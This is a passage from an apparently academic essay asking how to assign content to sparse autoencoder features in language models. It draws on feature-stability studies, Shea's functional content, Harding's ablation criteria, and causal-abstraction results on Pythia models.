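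Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. For the largest model tested, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30% of their features. Some unshared features had good descriptions. One, whose description scored 0.865 out of 1, indicated abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

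Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and a different design. In their own comparisons, the older design, which penalizes the total size of the weights, gave more stable features than the newer one, which keeps the k largest values. Features were also more stable with smaller dictionaries and longer training.

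Anthropic's researchers had compared features across two separately trained networks, which is a harder test in one respect. The activity of their Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with that of its counterpart in the second network. The median correlation was 0.72 for all features and 0.46 for neurons. These results don't contradict Paulo and Belrose's, because Anthropic's researchers tested whether features were active on the same text, not whether their directions matched, and allowed several features to share a partner. Together, the two studies suggest that some features, such as the one for Arabic script, are easy to find again and many others are not.

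Gerasimov and colleagues defend the method in a different way. Across several models and types of autoencoder, they found that the stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording, and each contributed little. In a simulation, they also showed that autoencoders trained separately can reliably find the same small *subspace*, such as a plane, but learn different directions within it.

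The days of the week may be an example. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 features traced out a cycle on the names of weekdays. Suppose the seven days lie around a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might place a direction at Monday, and another might place one halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Activity in the first direction would indicate Monday, and activity in the second would indicate "Monday or Tuesday". Both correlations would be real, and both would result from how the days are arranged in the network. On a theory that bases content on correlations, both labels would be correct, but the difference between them would come from the autoencoder's random seed.

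We could avoid this by treating a position in the plane as the signal, just as we could treat all the Arabic-script features as one signal. In the running example, adding a second feature that is active on exactly the 400 missed Arabic tokens gives a pair with 100% sensitivity and about 77% specificity. But someone has to decide which features belong together, and if they choose every feature that is active on Arabic text, they have already decided that the content is Arabic text.

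Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up a network's activations, not as a complete list of the features the network uses. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature can work well in a classifier without showing what computations the original model performs.

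## Does what the network does with a feature narrow its content?

If natural information is only the raw material for representation, something else has to select among a state's many candidate contents. Several philosophers propose that the content depends on how an animal or network uses the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also treats use as necessary for representation, because a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment and still have no state that represents it.

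Shea describes the general form of such theories. A system has internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlations. Those states interact in ways that help the system perform some task, and learning or natural selection explains why systems like this exist.

### Functional content

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, worked out a precise version for the sender-receiver games that Skyrms studied. They distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's *informational content* lists the probability of each state given the signal, which was Godfrey-Smith's alternative to the content vector. Its *functional content* lists how much each state contributes to keeping the sender and receiver using the signal as they do. Suppose each state has its own signal, but the receiver always responds with the worst possible act. The signals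 carry perfect information about the states, but they have no functional content because nobody gains from them.

A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that evolution or learning maintains, where neither player would gain by changing its behavior alone. To calculate that content, we first find a baseline, which is the average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and always chooses the best single act. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, we subtract the baseline from the payoff and replace any negative result with zero. We then multiply each result by the state's probability given the signal and scale the products so that they add up to 1.

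In one of their cases, there are three equally probable states but only two signals. Both players receive the same payoff.

| State | Payoff for act 1 | Payoff for act 2 | Payoff for act 3 | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | Signal 1, then act 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Signal 1, then act 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Signal 2, then act 3 |

Without signals, the best choice is always act 3, which pays 4 on average. After signal 1, the players receive 7 in state 1, which is 3 above this baseline, and 4 in state 2, which equals it. The informational content of signal 1 is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩, but its functional content is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩. The signal means "state 1", even though the sender also uses it in state 2.

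That neat result depends on the exact payoffs. If act 1 had a payoff of 4.3 in state 2, the functional content would be about ⟨0.91, 0.09, 0⟩, and a strict translation into words would be "state 1 or state 2". The translation changes suddenly even though the list changes gradually, just as a few stray activations removed the feature's propositional content on Skyrms's account.

Functional content also allows a signal to be false. In another game, males can send a costly signal of high quality. High-quality males always send it, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males who send it. At equilibrium, half of these signals come from low-quality males, so the informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩ and rules out neither quality. But both players do better than the baseline only when the male is high-quality. The functional content is therefore that the male is high-quality,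 which is false when a low-quality male sends the signal.

The definition still takes a list of states as given. Shea and colleagues discuss a game where the sender profits in one state and the receiver in another, and they consider merging the two states. They have no settled rule for when merging is legitimate, so Birch's partition problem remains.

### Shea's argument against Skyrms

Skyrms could say that a theory of meaning needs only information and that functional content is a useful extra. Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, replies with a case from neuroscience. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random. They earned a reward by moving their eyes in the shared direction, and did almost as well as the evidence allowed. Beck and colleagues (2008) argued that patterns of firing in two brain areas represent a probability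 for every possible direction of motion.

The same patterns also carry information about many other things, including the light on the monkey's retina, the firing in neighboring areas, the coming eye movement and the number of dots moving together. Beck and colleagues picked out the probabilities because calculating with them would explain how the monkeys earned so many rewards. Shea argues that facts about rewards therefore help to determine the content.

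He grants Skyrms the premise that the probabilities of the states and of the players' strategies determine all the information a signal carries. If information alone determined content, those probabilities would determine content too. In the monkeys' case they don't, so content must depend on something besides information.

Skyrms can answer this because he allows that some signals also have meaning derived from their function, which he treats as an addition to his theory. The example shows that neuroscientists want more than information when they ask what a pattern of firing codes for, but it doesn't rule out information as a simpler kind of meaning. Still, anyone who wants one name for a feature faces the same problem as the neuroscientists, and Shea seems right for that purpose.

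### Unmediated explanatory information

Shea built a full theory on this idea in 2018. A *task function* is a result that a system produces across varied circumstances and that learning or natural selection has stabilized. The content of the system's internal states is the part of their correlational information that explains, without relying on any further correlation, how the system performs its task functions. Shea calls this *unmediated explanatory information*.

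A robot that travels along a line to a power source might have an internal state that usually occurs at a certain place and also correlates with the brightness of the light there. Brightness helps to explain the robot's success only because it is a guide to place, so the state represents the place. Shea suggests a fallible test for such cases, which is to imagine strengthening or weakening one correlation while everything else stays the same. The correlation that makes the most difference to success is a good candidate for the content. If the robot is at the right place 95% of the time when the state occurs, raising that to 100% should help more than strengthening the correlation with brightness.

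An artificial condition, such as "the robot is at this place and nothing inside it is malfunctioning", would do even better on the test. Shea restricts the test to natural properties because artificial combinations are poor candidates for a causal explanation. The restriction would also exclude "Arabic script or 'banana'", and for a better reason than the shortness of an English phrase, but we now need to know which properties of text are natural enough to explain a network's success.

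Shea also applies the theory to a small neural network trained to sort objects into two boxes. A unit in its middle layer is active for one particular object. The unit's activity raises the probability of that object, of its visual features and of its category. Strengthening the unit's correlation with the object helps sorting exactly as much as strengthening its correlation with the category, because confusing two objects of the same category causes no sorting mistakes. Shea takes the unit to represent the object, because a process that goes from features to object to category explains how the network sorts, whereas a description that mentions the category at both later stages leaves out a step.

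### Is gradient descent the right kind of history?

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a language model's weights during training, tends to remove settings that cause errors and keep those that prevent them. Shea counts this as stabilization in his example of the sorting network, and adds that the useful correlations may develop during training instead of existing beforehand.

Harding (2023) applied ideas like these to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She observes that tasks are easier to specify for a trained network than for an animal, because engineers write down the objective. But pretraining and fine-tuning have different objectives, and models also perform tasks they learn from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. She leaves open whether this last kind of learning stabilizes anything. Selection also acts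 on whole models, since the less successful ones soon go out of use.

Counting gradient descent seems reasonable, and it greatly affects the test of non-trivial content. An untrained network has no task functions, so on Shea's theory its features have no content, however much information they carry. But the theory passes this part of the test by definition, so even a network whose random weights happened to match a trained network's exactly would have no content. Shea accepts the same consequence for a creature that comes into existence by chance, until survival or learning gives its behavior a history.

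A training history also doesn't give every feature in the network a content. Some features may contribute nothing to the task, and some may matter only to a task that concerns words. Predicting the next token is enough to make sense of a feature for Arabic script, but making sense of a feature named after a bridge may require a task that involves bridges. Harding reports that the philosophers Mollo and Millière suggest fine-tuning can set models tasks that involve the world in this way.

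### A screening-off test

We can try a simpler test before looking at what the network does. One condition *screens off* another from a signal if, when the first holds, the second makes no further difference to how often the signal occurs. The running example gives these rates.

| Among these tokens | We compare | Share on which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script (A) | Other Arabic text with sports reports (C) | 94.7% and 100% |
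| Non-Latin script (B) | Other non-Latin scripts with Arabic (A) | 5.2% and 95% |

Once we know that a token is in Arabic script, learning that it comes from a sports report hardly changes how likely the feature is to be active, so A nearly screens off C. But once we know only that a token is in a non-Latin script, learning that it is Arabic makes the feature about 18 times as likely to be active, so B doesn't screen off A. A is therefore the broadest of the three candidates for which learning that a narrower one holds makes little difference to that likelihood.

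The test works well on this short list. But like most of the earlier measures, it ranks "Arabic script" without its 400 inactive tokens above "Arabic script" itself, because the rate falls from 100% to zero when a token is one of those 400.

The screening-off test also depends only on the feature's activation rates, so we could run it on an untrained network or on a feature that nothing uses. Shea's condition concerns success at a task. To see how the two can differ, we can imagine three networks in which the feature is active on the same tokens but later layers use it differently. The middle columns of the table give invented figures for how much the feature reduces prediction error, in bits, on each kind of active token.

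| What later layers use the feature for | Arabic sports reports | Other Arabic | Other non-Latin | Latin | Functional content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Arabic letters | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | ⟨0.07, 0.93, 0, 0⟩ |
| Avoiding English words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | ⟨0.05, 0.72, 0.22, 0⟩ |
| Predicting football scores in Arabic | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⟨1, 0, 0, 0⟩ |

The last column is each saving multiplied by the probability of that kind of token given the feature's activity (5%, 71%, 22% and 2%), scaled so that the column adds up to 1, apart from rounding. This calculation changes one part of Shea and colleagues' definition, which compares every payoff with a single average. Some text is harder to predict than other text, so it is fairer to compare the network's error on the same token with and without the feature.

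The first network's feature means "Arabic script", the second's means "non-Latin script" and the third's means "Arabic-script sports report", yet the screening-off test favors A in all three. How a network uses a feature can therefore narrow its content in a way that can't be calculated from the activation rates. But the contents are this clear-cut only because the table contains zeros. If the first network's feature also saved 0.1 bits on other non-Latin scripts, the entry for those scripts would be about 0.03, and the strict content would again be "non-Latin script".

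### Testing use by changing the activations

Researchers have to intervene in a real network to find such savings. In *ablation*, they remove a feature from the activations, for instance by subtracting fᵢ(x)dᵢ, and measure how the output changes. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction dᵢ instead.

Under Harding's framework, such experiments need to show that a pattern of activations meets three criteria for representing a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

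A successful probe establishes the first criterion. For the second, Harding describes an ideal ablation, which makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If we remove information about whether the subject is singular, both should move toward 50%. If the output instead changed to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", that would not be evidence that the model had used information about number.

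To test for misrepresentation, researchers shift the activations toward the correct value and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a proposed explanation that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

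We could test our feature's apparent mistakes in the same way. If switching the feature off on the 2,200 active tokens in other non-Latin scripts improves the network's predictions, its activity there was an error, which supports A over B. If switching the feature on for the 400 missed Arabic tokens improves predictions, its inactivity there was an error too. That would be a reason to prefer "Arabic script" to "Arabic script without those 400 tokens", and none of the statistical measures gave us one. The second test might not work if another feature already covers the missed tokens, as happens in absorption.

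Real interventions only approximate Harding's ideal. One common method is to train a linear probe, remove the directions the probe used, and repeat until linear probes can no longer recover the property. A nonlinear probe sometimes still can, and the method may also remove information about other properties. A network may have backup mechanisms, so a feature can matter even if ablating it changes little. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree. She recommends comparing an intervention's effects with those of random changes of the same size, and checking that the output stays the same on inputs for which the property is irrelevant.

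*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but objects to other parts of her account. Harding defines representation relative to a task, which the paper considers best avoided in a general theory. The paper also drops her criterion about misrepresentation because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Even if a general theory can do without that criterion, a researcher who calls our feature's activity on Hebrew text a mistake needs some account of error, and Harding's criterion can at least be tested.

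### Rivals that use can't separate

Even a perfect ablation may not determine which of several contents a feature has. If later layers use the feature to predict Arabic letters, its activity might mean that the current token is in Arabic script or that the next one probably will be. Either correlation could help explain the network's success. The feature might also indicate the Arabic language rather than the script, which Persian and Urdu also use.

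Shea's own neuroscientific example has this problem. The experimenters rewarded all directions of motion equally, so the probability that the dots were moving in a given direction rose and fell with the expected reward for looking that way. Other experiments had found that rewards strongly affect neurons in one of the two areas. Shea thinks this would suggest that those neurons code for expected reward (probability times the size of the reward). He also mentions later evidence for a third possibility, that they track how important a stimulus is, whether good or bad.

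Harding suggests looking for inputs that fit some of the rival contents but not others. For our feature, we could ablate it on Persian text and on Arabic written in Latin letters. This can settle how the network behaves now. But if neither kind of text occurred in training, the test can't show which correlation explains the network's success in training, because both explain it equally well. Harding accepts that when properties are too closely correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. The way the network uses the feature can still rule out many candidates, but we may have to accept a small group of contents instead of one.

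### Can causal tests become trivial?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a different objection. They examine *causal abstraction*, a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both produce the same output.

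Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect mapping exists between any network and any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can in principle produce any output, and that the network solves the task. Because every layer keeps inputs distinct, no information about the input is lost, which is also why mutual information couldn't distinguish one layer from another. A complicated enough mapping can therefore recover the input and set activations that lead to the required answer.

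They tested the idea on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They ran a model on two sentences and moved the part of the translated activations that should hold this variable from one run to the other. They then counted how often the model gave the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

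Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible nonlinear mapping, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models of every size with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect results throughout training, although the model only began to do the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings gave nearly perfect results only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress.

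This is strong evidence that a successful intervention isn't enough to establish what a network was doing. It is also a problem for Harding's tests, because they depend on which probes count as plausible stand-ins for the later layers. If any nonlinear probe counts, a researcher might be able to "correct" almost any property in a random network.

The tests of our feature partly avoid this objection because they use a fixed direction. Subtracting or adding that direction involves no mapping trained to produce the desired output, so the theorem doesn't imply that either test must succeed. The objection applies again if researchers search through many directions until one has the effect they want, although a search among single directions is far less flexible than an eight-layer mapping.

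Another check is whether the mapping generalizes. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. A mapping that works only for the names it has seen has probably memorized a way to get the right answers. This test helps in practice, but it gives no general rule for how complicated a mapping may be, and other mappings in their experiments did work on unseen inputs.

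Shea suggested linearity as a limit in 2014. He argued that if anything may count as a state's way of carrying a content, we can't distinguish a real internal representation from a convenient description of behavior. A quantity we can read from neurons by a weighted sum seems direct enough to be real. Harding likewise offers linearity as a constraint that further evidence could overturn. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but say they can't formalize the intuition behind their results. Linear mappings also sometimes succeeded more often than the model itself, which suggests that even linear mappings can learn part of the task.
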